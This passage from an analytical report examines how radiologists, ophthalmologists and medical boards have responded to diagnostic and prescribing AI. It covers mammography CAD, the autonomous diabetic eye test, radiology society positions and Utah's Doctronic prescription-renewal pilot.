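Only the number of non-invasive cancers rose, and some of those would never have harmed the woman. The last row is the most worrying because it compares the same radiologists with and without CAD. They missed about 17% of cancers when they used it and 10% when they didn't. Perhaps they looked less closely at areas the software had not marked. But the study was not randomized, and Lehman and colleagues advise caution about this result because it comes from a subgroup.

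False marks are one reason a program that does well in the laboratory can disappoint in a clinic. On the most optimistic estimate, computer-aided detection (CAD) would help a radiologist find one extra cancer per 1,000 women, but she would have to dismiss between 2,000 and 4,000 false marks to find it.

In an earlier study of mammograms from 1998 to 2002, Joshua Fenton and colleagues found that CAD lowered radiologists' overall accuracy, as *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging* reports. By 2015 CAD cost more than $400 million a year, and Fenton urged Congress to stop paying for it in *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD*.

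The best result for CAD came from a large British trial, cited in *Detecting and classifying lesions in mammograms with Deep Learning*, in which one reader with CAD did about as well as two readers without it. British screening uses two readers for each mammogram, so CAD could have saved one reader's time. American screening normally uses one reader, so CAD added a cost there without replacing anyone.

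The timing suggests that payment drove the spread of computer-aided detection (CAD). *Artificial Intelligence for the Future Radiology Diagnostic Service* reports that Medicare raised the fee because low pay had left too few radiologists willing to read mammograms, and attributes the "dramatically" wider use of CAD to the increase. *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings*, a review, lists both profitability in some settings and reports of better detection as reasons for uptake. But clinics were also replacing film with digital images, which software can analyse without a scanning step.

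Radiologists therefore adopted a paid assistive tool before anyone had shown that it worked in ordinary practice. That makes it harder for them to insist on strict proof for software that would take over their work. Their partial defence is that a radiologist can overrule an assistive tool when it is wrong.

### An eye test without an eye doctor

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina and eventually cause blindness, often without early symptoms. The American Academy of Ophthalmology recommends yearly screening, according to *Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Early Diagnosis of Retinal Diseases*. Many patients miss it, partly because it usually requires a separate appointment with an eye specialist.

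In 2018 the FDA authorised an autonomous test called IDx-DR (now LumineticsCore) that primary care clinics can run themselves. A staff member with brief training photographs both eyes, and the software checks the pictures for signs of disease, such as bleeding and tiny bulges in the blood vessels. If it detects more than mild disease, the clinic refers the patient to an eye specialist. Otherwise the patient repeats the test in 12 months.

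*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* describes the trial the FDA relied on, which included 900 patients who had diabetes but no known eye disease. Specialist graders determined which patients had eye disease by examining more detailed images of the same eyes. The software caught 87.2% of patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of the others. It could produce a result for 96.1% of patients.

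About 24% of the trial's patients had the disease. At that rate, among 1,000 patients with usable pictures, the software would correctly refer about 207, miss 31 and refer 71 unnecessarily, so about three-quarters of its referrals would be correct. In a clinic where only 10% of patients had the disease, about half of the referrals would be correct. A patient referred unnecessarily has to go to an extra appointment. A patient whose disease the software misses gets another test a year later, if she returns.

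Eye specialists did not fight this test the way anesthesiologists fought Sedasys. *A reimbursement framework for artificial intelligence in healthcare* goes further and describes it as "supported by all stakeholders". Its lead author, Michael Abràmoff, founded the company that makes the test, so that description deserves some scepticism. However, co-author Michael Repka worked on health policy for the American Academy of Ophthalmology. He may not have written on the Academy's behalf, but his involvement suggests that at least some of its leaders wanted to help decide how insurers would pay for the software rather than oppose it.

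Ophthalmologists also had little income to lose, because they earn fees by treating the disease and the test sends them patients. *Artificial Intelligence in Diabetic Retinopathy and Diabetic Macular Edema* cites an analysis in which patients screened by AI were more likely to get a referral and a confirmed diagnosis. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial* reports a trial at a specialist clinic in Bangladesh in which the software helped the clinic's doctors get through more work. Optometrists, who do many routine diabetic eye examinations, have more reason to worry about their income. The ophthalmologists' acceptance of the test is therefore consistent with concern for their own income as well as for patients.

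### How a billing code comes about

The AI eye test got its own billing code, CPT 92229, in 2021. To get a code, the company or a medical society applies to the AMA's CPT Editorial Panel, which hears from specialty societies and votes. A permanent code requires wide use, published evidence and, where the law demands it, FDA clearance of the device. New products can rarely show wide use, so most start with a temporary code.

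Medicare, not the panel, makes the final decision on price. For most permanent codes, a committee of the AMA and the specialty societies first estimates the doctor's time and effort and the cost of staff and equipment, then recommends a value to Medicare. No doctor does any work in an autonomous eye test, so the payment for 92229 covers only the clinic's costs.

The National Committee for Quality Assurance, which rates US health plans, changed its rules to count an autonomous AI examination towards a plan's score for diabetic eye care, according to *A reimbursement framework*. This gave insurers another reason to support the test. The American Diabetes Association had recognised the test in its 2020 standards of care.

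The AMA owns the codes and earns about half its revenue, after direct costs, from coding books and data, so it has some interest, though a narrow one, in the spread of AI. Hospitals, insurers and software companies pay for a licence to the code set, so the AMA earns little or nothing extra when doctors use a particular code more often. It would lose more if AI companies sold subscriptions to patients, or if insurers paid clinics a flat sum per patient, because nobody would need a code for each service. The AMA therefore gains most from AI that fits into fee-for-service medicine, whether assistive or autonomous.

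Doctors have a conflicting interest in Medicare payment for AI, because Medicare must offset the cost of new services in its fee schedule by paying less for others. Each well-paid AI code can therefore reduce doctors' fees. The American College of Radiology (ACR) made this point to the White House in October 2025. It asked Medicare to pay for clinicians' work with AI, but with money from outside the existing fee schedule (ACR, 2025).

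### How often clinics use the eye test

The billing code has not made AI eye screening common. *Artificial Intelligence in Diabetic Retinopathy* cites an analysis showing that fewer than 5% of diabetic patients had AI screening between 2019 and 2023. The true share may be much lower. Kevin Wu and colleagues counted 15,097 claims for the code by mid-2023 in a study of US insurance claims published in *NEJM AI* that year. Even if their database held only a tenth of all such claims, the total would be about 150,000 tests for some 38 million people with diabetes in the US.

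Legal risk probably doesn't explain this low use. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* reports that the manufacturer accepts liability by contract. The AMA has asked developers of autonomous AI to do this since 2019. The same review cites the company's report that over 1,000 clinics have the system, but those clinics may seldom use it.

Cost and convenience probably matter more. A mammography centre that bought CAD received extra money for examinations it was already doing. A primary care clinic that buys the eye test has to find room for a camera, train staff and add several minutes to a visit, for a modest fee. National health services face this problem differently because they pay for the whole screening programme and keep any savings. *Diabetes and artificial intelligence beyond the closed loop* reports that UK eye screening has used automated grading on a large scale for many years,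 with acceptable safety and gains in efficiency.

### Radiology since Hinton's prediction

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it obvious that within five years, or perhaps ten, software would read images better than radiologists did.

American hospitals wanted more radiologists. Deena Mousa reported in *Works in Progress* in 2025 that US training programs had offered a record 1,208 radiology posts that year, 4% more than in 2024, and that vacancy rates were at an all-time high. Radiologists' average income was $520,000, about 48% more than in 2015, making radiology the second-best-paid specialty. The Royal College of Radiologists' 2024 census put Britain's shortage of consultant radiologists at 29% and projected that it would reach 39% by 2029. Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had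 spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but still right about the direction.

These figures show that AI had not yet reduced the demand for radiologists, but they don't measure how well it reads images. If software cuts the time per scan by 20% while the number of scans rises by 25%, radiologists spend as much time reading scans as before (0.8 × 1.25 = 1). Cheaper reading can lead doctors to order more scans. Radiologists also do work that the software doesn't replace, such as taking biopsies and advising other doctors on which scan to order.

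Imaging volumes are rising and radiologists are scarce, as Siddiqui (2026) writes in *Addressing Radiology's Workforce Crisis*. He proposes that radiologists build AI models to address this, and he runs a company that helps them do so.

AI has so far relieved less of this pressure than one might expect. About half of US radiologists use it in some way, according to AuntMinnie's opinion article *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk*, which gives no source for the figure. Many of the tools are designed to detect a single abnormality. Curtis Langlotz, a former president of the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that such software can slow radiologists down because they have to work out which findings are false.

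Poorly integrated AI tools add to radiologists' work. Imaging Technology News' *Taming AI Sprawl in Radiology* (2026) describes a radiologist opening a chest scan with a possible lung nodule. One tool puts its findings in the image archive, another puts a risk score in a separate list, and a third needs its own login. The tools also differ in what they flag as urgent. A radiologist may ignore all three just to finish reading the scan.

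Training radiologists has become a harder problem than Hinton expected. Kay Wu (2026) argues in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* that radiologists can safely hand over tasks that software does reliably, but only if they understand those tasks well enough to spot the software's mistakes.

### The American College of Radiology on autonomous reading

In 2020 the ACR and the RSNA asked the FDA to hold off on creating an approval route for autonomous AI in radiology. They worried that the software might fail on scanners or patients unlike those in its training data, and that nobody had a reliable way to monitor it over time. The software would also have to notice unexpected findings, such as a lung tumour on a scan ordered for a broken rib. "We believe this level of safety is a long way off," they wrote (Ridley, *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI*). They wanted assistive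 tools to become more widespread first, and doctors to document how well those tools worked.

The societies did accept one kind of autonomous AI: software that searches scans for conditions such as osteoporosis or fatty liver in patients who came for another reason, and sends the results straight to the patient's care team. Radiologists often notice these conditions, but the finding is easy to miss in their reports. This work brings radiologists little or no extra money, whereas reading normal scans brings in a great deal. The societies' line between acceptable and unacceptable autonomy therefore matches their members' financial interest, but it also makes medical sense. If software overlooks osteoporosis in an accident victim, she is no worse off than she would have been without it, but if it wrongly clears a scan that nobody else reads, the patient may lose her only chance of a diagnosis.

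By 2024 the societies were discussing autonomy in more detail. The ACR, the RSNA and their European, Canadian and Australasian counterparts published a joint statement that considered how to assess tools for possible autonomous use (AuntMinnieEurope, *Global societies issue statement on use of radiology AI*). In October 2025 the ACR told the White House that "hypothetical" autonomous systems should operate only under the oversight of qualified users. This position was looser than its 2020 request that nobody use such systems yet, though how much looser depends on what "oversight" means.

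In spring 2026 the ACR's council approved a guideline on imaging AI, which the ACR (2026) calls the first of its kind. It advises practices to test each tool on their own patients before use, watch for declining performance and decide in advance when to switch a tool off. The draft submitted to the council defines a qualified user as a licensed physician who could provide the same service without the AI. Another draft, apparently an earlier one, referred to licensed practitioners, which could have included some nurse practitioners. If the approved guideline kept the narrower wording, it protects radiologists from competition from other professions as well as from software.

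The ACR's latest step is an accreditation program for facilities that use AI, announced on 1 December 2026 (Imaging Technology News, *ACR Creates Radiology Facility AI Accreditation Program*, 2026). The program will start with ten pilot sites in 2027 and assess how they choose, introduce and monitor their AI tools (Jeffries, *ACR launches world’s 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities*, 2026).

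### A dispute over assistive tools

The societies have also opposed looser rules for software that doesn't threaten radiologists' jobs. In 2021 they urged the US health department to reject a plan to exempt several kinds of assistive imaging software from FDA review before sale, according to the ACR's *Radiology Societies Urge HHS to Reject Proposed Deregulation of Specific AI Software* (2021). In October 2025 the FDA received a petition on behalf of the company Harrison.ai for a narrower exemption, which would let a manufacturer with one cleared product of a given type sell similar ones without a new review if it monitored them.

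The RSNA opposed the petition outright. The ACR (2026) instead listed changes it wanted if the FDA granted the petition, including public summaries of each product's performance and a rule limiting the main users to people who can read the images unaided. The ACR also wanted manufacturers and hospitals to take part in a national registry, and named its own, Assess-AI, as an example. The ACR might well gain customers from such a rule, but an independent registry would also catch failures that a manufacturer had reason to play down.

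The ACR suggested that if only qualified readers could use a product, the FDA could consider testing the software's accuracy alone, without requiring evidence that it improves their reading. This is hard to reconcile with the history of CAD, which performed well when tested alone but failed because radiologists did not find more cancers when they used it. Only a study of radiologists using the software can reveal that problem.

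The FDA rejected the petition on 1 April 2026. It cited variable performance, the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring after sale, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*. Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* reports that the agency also argued that one clearance doesn't prove a manufacturer is competent to develop its next product.

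The societies criticised software that radiologists would keep control of, which is some evidence that their objections were not protectionist. But the ACR also raised financial concerns in its letter. Its members complained that nobody pays them to check whether AI works, and they feared that products without FDA clearance would have trouble getting permanent billing codes.

### From two readers to one, and from one to none

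The Swedish screening trial shows how software can replace part of a specialist's work without acting alone. Radiologists using AI found more cancers with 44% less reading. The software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The final results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, also covered cancers found between screening rounds, which are often ones that screening missed. There were 1.55 of these per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 under ordinary double reading, so the smaller workload did not lead to more missed cancers.

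Radiologists' leaders have welcomed this use of AI. When the trial's early results appeared in 2023, Katharine Halliday, then president of the Royal College of Radiologists, said that AI could save clinicians time and help them make decisions, but that radiologists were irreplaceable. The UK has almost a third fewer consultants in the field than it needs, so British radiologists have little reason to defend the second reading to protect their jobs.

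In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara received European clearance for software that reports clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist reading them, according to Constantin's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI* (2026). All other mammograms still go to at least one radiologist, according to Pixel Magazine's *IA alemã recebe primeira aprovação CE para dispensar radiologista* (2026). Vara estimates that about 97% of screening mammograms are normal. If the software cleared 600 of every 1,000 mammograms, radiologists would avoid 1,200 of the 2,000 readings that double reading requires.

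A cancer missed in one of those 600 would go undetected until the woman's next screening or her first symptoms. The Swedish trial can't show whether it is safe to leave mammograms unread by any radiologist, because at least one radiologist looked at every mammogram. Clearance also doesn't require any screening program to drop its two-reader rule. But Vara (2026) says its AI already serves more than half of Germany's breast screening program, so it would have existing users to build on.

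Similar software exists for chest X-rays. In *AI in Practice*, the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM), which wrote the 2026 guideline with the ACR, advertised a session about a product that clears normal chest examinations. This suggests that the society doesn't oppose such products outright, though hosting a vendor isn't an endorsement. The Australian and New Zealand college is more cautious and asks its members to supervise AI closely, according to AuntMinnie's *RANZCR urges radiology AI oversight*. At a debate reported by the RSNA, a radiologist named Hong compared four generative models on chest X-rays. Depending on the model, 28% to 67% of the reports were acceptable, and 5% to 55% contained invented findings. Those results are a good reason to test each product separately, but they are weak evidence about software that only has to recognise a clearly normal image.

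In the United States, the dispute is now between hospital managers and radiologists. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, said in March 2026 that he could replace "a great deal of radiologists" with AI if the rules allowed it, according to Radiology Business' *CEO of America's largest public hospital system*. He wanted to save money on specialists who had become more expensive as demand grew. Jack Brunner, the head of radiology for Los Angeles County's health department, called the idea unrealistic and unhelpful, according to AuntMinnie's *ARRS*.

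### How much radiologists' opposition explains

Radiologists mostly support assistive AI, so opposition from them explains little about how quickly it has spread. Computer-aided detection (CAD) spread when Medicare paid for it. Newer tools have spread more slowly. Extra fees for using them are rare, and false alarms and separate logins take up radiologists' time. Opposition also doesn't explain why radiologists' pay has risen, because a successful campaign against AI could have protected their existing jobs but would not have produced more scans to read.

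Opposition from the American College of Radiology (ACR) may help explain why autonomous reading remains rare in the United States. The ACR asked the FDA to hold off on autonomous systems, and five years later it was still describing them as hypothetical. It has never said what error rate or trial result would change its mind, which is a reason to doubt that its objection would yield to evidence. A regulator could also adopt a narrower rule that lets software clear only the most obviously normal images and requires radiologists to recheck a sample.

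Other evidence favours the ACR. Its objection in 2020 covered normal chest X-rays as well as the far better-paid CT scans, so it did not concentrate on the most lucrative work. The FDA, which earns nothing from reading scans, has been similarly strict about software that leaves the radiologist in charge. Federal law has required a qualified physician to interpret mammograms since the 1990s, long before software could have done the job. Katz would need Congress to change that law before he could let AI read mammograms alone, whatever the radiologists' societies said. If trials of software like Vara's went well and a bill to change the law were then introduced, the ACR's response would be much better evidence of its motives than anything it has written so far.

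## AI prescription renewals in Utah and laws on AI practising medicine

Utah can waive its own rules on who may practise medicine, but it can't let AI read mammograms alone, because federal law requires a doctor to interpret them. On 6 January 2026 it announced a waiver for Doctronic, a company that offers a free medical chatbot and $39 video visits with doctors. The waiver lets Doctronic's AI renew prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) describes this as the first such program any US state has approved. In the first phase a doctor still approved every renewal, but the dispute over the program is the clearest evidence so far of how doctors respond to AI that would act without them.

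### What Utah waived

Utah's legislature created the state's regulatory sandbox for AI in 2024 by passing Senate Bill 149, sponsored by Senator Kirk Cullimore and Representative Jefferson Moss. The officials who run the sandbox can waive a rule only if the regulator of the profession concerned also signs, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. A waiver lasts up to 12 months, and the office may now extend it twice. The Better Utah Institute attributes the option of a second extension to a 2026 bill by Representative Paul Cutler, which passed the state House 69–0.

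The state and Doctronic signed their contract in October 2025, more than two months before announcing it. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the state's licensing division will not punish the company for unlicensed practice when its AI renews a prescription within the agreed limits. The division also will not discipline a doctor merely for being named as the prescriber on such a renewal, if she relied on the AI and had no contact with the patient.

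The office gives a different impression in its published questions and answers, where it says licensing standards for the responsible professionals are "untouched". Patients keep their right to sue, and Doctronic has malpractice insurance that explicitly covers the AI, according to Medical Economics (2026). So a patient could seek damages for a bad renewal, but the state has promised not to discipline the doctor named on it.

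Supporters of the pilot expect it to help patients who run out of medicine because they can't reach a doctor in time. All but five of Utah's counties are short of primary care doctors in at least part of the county, according to Doctronic's application. Matt Pavelle, one of the company's founders, told Fierce Healthcare (*Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*) that about 30% of the harm from missed medication comes from "friction" in getting a prescription. His figure includes patients who can't afford their drugs, and quicker renewals would not help them.

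### How a renewal works

A patient proves her identity online and photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose and checks that the name matches. It then looks for a more recent prescription through Surescripts, a national network for electronic prescribing. If it finds a different dose there, it passes the case to a doctor.

Next, the AI asks what the drug is for, whether it is working and whether it has caused side effects. It also asks about allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and any blood tests the drug requires. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the AI recommends a 30-, 60- or 90-day renewal. If they conflict or suggest a complication, the AI must refer the patient to a doctor. The patient can also ask for a doctor at any point. The pharmacist can see that AI produced the renewal and can query it.

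Doctronic's AI can renew prescriptions for about 190 drugs. Fierce Healthcare reports 191, and *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a Stanford paper, reports 192. The drugs include contraceptives and common treatments for blood pressure, diabetes, depression and thyroid disease. The AI may not start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance, and the company excluded injections. Patients also need a visit with a clinician, in person or by video, after a limited number of renewals.

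The list includes the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, which can cause serious bleeding, although Pavelle called it "very conservative". The original list also included flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug that can itself trigger dangerous rhythms, and butalbital, a barbiturate found in some headache pills, but the state has removed both.

### What the first 250 cases are

The signed agreement has three phases:

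| Phase | Cases | Doctor's check |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 patients | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 patients | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

For the first phase, the agreement set a total of 250 patients across all the drugs. Some accounts differ from the agreement. The law firm Hooper Lundy's *Utah Launches Nation's First State-Approved AI Prescription Refill Program* (2026), for example, reported in January that doctors would review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class.

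The state later adopted a rule close to the law firm's version. Each group of drugs now moves to phase two separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval. If the groups match the nine or so classes in the agreement's drug list, doctors will check about 2,250 prescriptions in advance. The change could matter a good deal for blood thinners, because under the old rule the AI could have started renewing them on its own after doctors had checked mostly blood-pressure tablets.

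The agreement lists how often the AI's decisions match doctors' as a benchmark, but sets no minimum. Utah was stricter with Legion Health, whose AI renews some psychiatric prescriptions in a later pilot. Legion's AI must match doctors on more than 98% of its first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce.

### Results after five months

In May 2026 Utah published results from the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. The reviewing doctors, who worked for Doctronic, agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, about the rest. They thought 69% of the referrals were appropriate and 31% too cautious, as TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports.

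Per 1,000 requests, that works out as follows:

| AI's decision | Doctor agreed | Doctor disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Renew (720) | 655 | 65 |
| Refer to a doctor (280) | 193 | 87 |

The doctors therefore agreed with the AI in about 85% of all cases. An over-cautious referral takes up some of the patient's time, whereas a wrong renewal could harm her. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. That would reduce the 87 over-cautious referrals but might increase the 65 wrong renewals. The state wrote that it was in no hurry for the system to become less cautious.

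A second doctor reviewed the disputed renewals and usually thought the first had been wrong to ask for more. Counting every renewal that either doctor found appropriate raises the figure from 91% to 97%. But this second review could only improve the AI's score, because the published account describes no second check of the renewals the first doctor had approved. A second doctor might have objected to some of those.

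*Healthcare AI*, a set of slides from the State of Utah for the medical board, says that doctors agreed with the AI as often as with each other. This claim has the same problem, and testing it would require two doctors to judge the same ordinary cases independently.

The percentages are also hard to interpret because neither Fierce Healthcare nor TechTarget gives the sample size, though Fierce Healthcare calls it small. If the sample had been 250 requests, the 91% would be based on 180 recommended renewals and have a margin of error of about four percentage points either way. A sample that size would also reveal very little about rare harm. Even if 250 renewals caused no serious injury, the true rate of serious injury could plausibly be as high as 1 in 80.

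### Why 91% is not a fall from 99%

Before the pilot, Doctronic reported that its AI's treatment plans matched doctors' plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care video visits. Utah officials said this analysis helped inform their decision, according to Medical Economics. Both of Doctronic's founders co-wrote the study.

The 99.2% and 91% figures measure different things. In urgent care, the AI proposed treatment for new complaints, and its first diagnosis matched the doctor's in only 81% of cases. Treatment plans can match even when diagnoses differ, because rest and fluids suit several infections. In Utah, the AI had to decide whether a patient should stay on a particular drug. The 91% therefore suggests that the 99.2% was a poor guide to how the AI would perform at renewals, but it is no evidence that the AI got worse.

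Agreement also doesn't measure whether patients were safe. Suppose a woman taking lisinopril for blood pressure is pregnant and doesn't mention it. The drug can harm the fetus, but the AI recommends a renewal, and a doctor who reads only the AI's summary approves it. The case counts as a success because the doctor and the AI agreed. Alan Smith, who chairs the medical board, said in May that the AI depends on what patients tell it and that they may leave things out.

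Access to medical records would help the AI, though doctors also renew prescriptions with incomplete information. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether the pilot should require access to records from the patient's usual clinic, and compares the AI's information with what clinicians ordinarily have. The slides list better record access and continuity of care among the later changes to the pilot.

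### Where the pilot stood in late 2026

About three months after the pilot's launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic had rated the cases in which doctors disagreed with the AI as posing at most a minor-to-moderate risk. The office acknowledged that it had no robust evidence of benefit yet, because it had left most measurements of benefit to later phases. Outside researchers had found security weaknesses in Doctronic's chatbot, but the office thought the pilot's safeguards greatly limited the risk to ordinary users.

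Doctronic's own doctors supplied the early results, but the state has also started an independent evaluation. Seven months into the pilot, every renewal still needed a doctor's approval. The agreement was due to end in October 2026, and the office's published answers record no extension, so it is unclear whether the pilot continued after that.

The sandbox now extends beyond renewals. Nolla Health's AI is allowed to diagnose mild acne and prescribe creams for it. At first, two independent doctors must approve each prescription. The company can't advance unless the doctors agree with the AI at least 95% of the time and the AI misses none of its mandatory stops. The state mentions about 40 further proposals in its slides.

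### The licensing board asks for suspension

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately, "pending further discussion". It had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, and that patients who are not reassessed may "remain on outdated or suboptimal therapy for months or years". It also wrote that AI or "other financial motivations" had overridden the duty to protect patients.

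The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials answered that doctors were checking every renewal, that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and that the state had no financial interest in the result. They reminded the board that its role was advisory and objected that its members had agreed on the letter outside a public meeting.

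The medical board had good reason to complain that nobody consulted it before the launch, because Doctronic's own application had presented the pilot as a chance for the board to learn and develop policy. The board's demand to suspend the pilot was less well founded, because a doctor was still approving each prescription. The more pressing question was what evidence the state would require before doctors stopped doing so.

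Eight doctors and three physician assistants on the 14-member board had signed the letter, but neither of the two members who represent the public had. The Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) for 21 May show that the board ratified the letter unanimously with both public members present. The board also voted to meet the AI office about how to regulate such pilots, and the two have since set up a working group.

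### What other medical bodies and scholars want

The AMA and the American College of Physicians had both warned against AI prescriptions, according to Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026). In June the American College of Physicians (2026) wrote to the board, making a more detailed case than the board had. The College argued that a refill request may be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse. It doubted that agreement rates alone could show safety, and wanted to know whether the AI missed important problems or served some groups of patients worse than others.

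The college asked the board to oppose autonomous renewals "unless and until" independent evidence showed them to be safe, effective and fair, so its position could change. But it also demanded "appropriate physician oversight". If that means a doctor must approve each renewal, renewals could not be autonomous, whatever the evidence showed.

Michelle McOmber of the Utah Medical Association told the Utah Medical Board in June that AI should not replace care, and suggested deciding what AI can do in medicine now and then slowly extending it (Utah Medical Board, *Meeting Minutes*, 2026). At the same meeting, the Federation of State Medical Boards said that its guidance covered AI as a tool for clinicians and that it had no guidance on autonomous use.

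Some academics criticise the pilot without wanting to stop it. Michelle Mello of Stanford argued in *JAMA Health Forum* that the contract left Doctronic's accountability for injuries unclear. She also warned that companies may change a product substantially after a state accepts it. An analysis in the same journal found meaningful safeguards but little evidence from before the launch, and recommended independent evaluation and public reporting, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*. Utah has since listed Mello as one of its healthcare AI advisers.

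Mark Sendak, a doctor who runs a health AI company and is also on that list, told the board that a sandbox helps balance the competing concerns. He thought front-line clinicians should help solve the problems. Eric Bressman has proposed a way of licensing AI that would apply well beyond Utah, and he wants a common standard for deciding when a system is ready to practise.

A better trial could settle part of the argument. For example, independent doctors could see a random sample of the AI's patients and take their own histories, without knowing what the AI had decided. They could then discover facts that a review of the AI's summaries would miss, such as a pregnancy missing from the summary. Researchers could also compare the AI's errors with those that clinics make in ordinary renewals.

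### The federal bill and the resolution against it

A state sandbox doesn't suspend federal law. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that neither state nor federal law allows AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene in Utah. Doctronic's position therefore depends partly on the FDA not intervening, which could change under a later administration.

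H.R. 238, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, would change the federal rule so that AI could count as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs if the FDA has authorised the product and the state allows it. Representative David Schweikert, an Arizona Republican, introduced it in January 2025, and the House referred it to its Energy and Commerce Committee. His similar 2023 bill expired without becoming law, and this one will too unless Congress passes it before the session ends in January 2027.

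In March 2026 Roxanne Tyroch, a doctor in the AMA's private practice section, cited H.R. 238 and Doctronic in a resolution asking the AMA to write two model bills. One would declare that AI will not be a "prescriptive or care management substitute for a physician". The other would stop the Federation of State Medical Boards from enabling AI "providers" to get independent licences. The second bill targeted the wrong body, since state boards issue the licences.

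Tyroch was also responding to a rival model bill that the Cicero Institute, a policy group in Texas, had drafted for states that want to permit autonomous AI providers. Her resolution was one member's proposal. The policy that the full House of Delegates adopted in June was milder and set conditions for autonomous prescribing, though in November the AMA ruled out a physician's licence for AI.

### State laws on titles and therapy

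*Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*, by the law firm Quarles, explains that most state laws on medicine and pharmacy assume a prescriber is human. Some states have begun to require this explicitly.

California's Assembly Bill 489, by Assemblymember Mia Bonta, became law in 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It bars companies from using titles or wording that imply a licensed health professional is providing care when AI is providing it. The law still allows a chatbot to discuss a rash, but its maker can't call it "Doctor". The California Medical Association sponsored the bill. Oregon passed a similar law in 2025 to protect nursing titles.

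Illinois went further with House Bill 1806, which prohibits AI from providing therapy or making therapeutic decisions, with fines of up to $10,000 for each violation. Licensed therapists may still use AI for paperwork and to suggest treatment plans, provided they review the plans. Representative Bob Morgan sponsored the bill, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it in August 2025.

Utah regulates mental health chatbots less strictly than Illinois, which bars companies from offering therapy through them. Utah's House Bill 452 of 2025, by Moss and Cullimore, requires a mental health chatbot to disclose that it is AI and limits what its owner may do with personal information.

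The California rule addresses deception and does not restrict useful software, so it is hard to call protectionist even though a medical association sponsored it. The Illinois ban is easier to call protectionist because it protects therapists from a competitor and makes no exception for a product that does well in trials. But bad advice to a suicidal patient can be fatal, and legislators may have doubted that a warning label would prevent such deaths.

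### Whether the opposition in Utah was protectionist

Protecting income is a weak explanation for the opposition to Doctronic, since doctors often renew prescriptions unpaid. Doctors could worry that renewals are the first step towards AI that takes over whole visits, and the acne pilot makes that concern reasonable. Still, Public Citizen (2026), which has no medical fees to protect, also supported the board's call for suspension.

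A stronger objection to the board's position is that doctors don't always make the fresh assessment it insisted each refill needs. Doctronic notes in its application that clinicians often renew prescriptions without contacting the patient, and cites a 2024 AMA article titled "Physicians can save 2 hours a day with annual prescription refills". A patient with a year's prescription could collect four 90-day supplies without anyone asking about side effects, whereas Doctronic's AI has to ask each time. The board could answer that a doctor who writes a year's prescription usually knows the patient, but that is an argument for access to records and regular visits rather than for reassessment at every refill.

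The objections also differ in whether evidence could answer them. The American College of Physicians described the kind of study it wanted, but not the result that would satisfy it. The board asked for discussion and then joined a working group. Of the three, only Tyroch's proposal clearly left no role for evidence, because her first model bill would have applied however well the AI performed. The AMA's delegates chose a different policy.

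Instead of suspension, the board could have asked that doctors keep checking every renewal until an independent evaluation is complete. The American College of Physicians asked for something close to this. Board members' anger at learning of the pilot after its launch explains their demand for suspension at least as well as protectionism would.

The prediction that doctors would oppose such AI was more accurate than the prediction that they would *block* it. The board couldn't stop the pilot, and the state approved others. But Zach Boyd, who heads the AI office, told the board about changes his staff had made since it raised its concerns. The state also extended doctors' advance checks to 250 prescriptions in each drug group, so more checks are required before renewals can become autonomous. It is unclear whether the state did this because of the doctors' objections or the early results.
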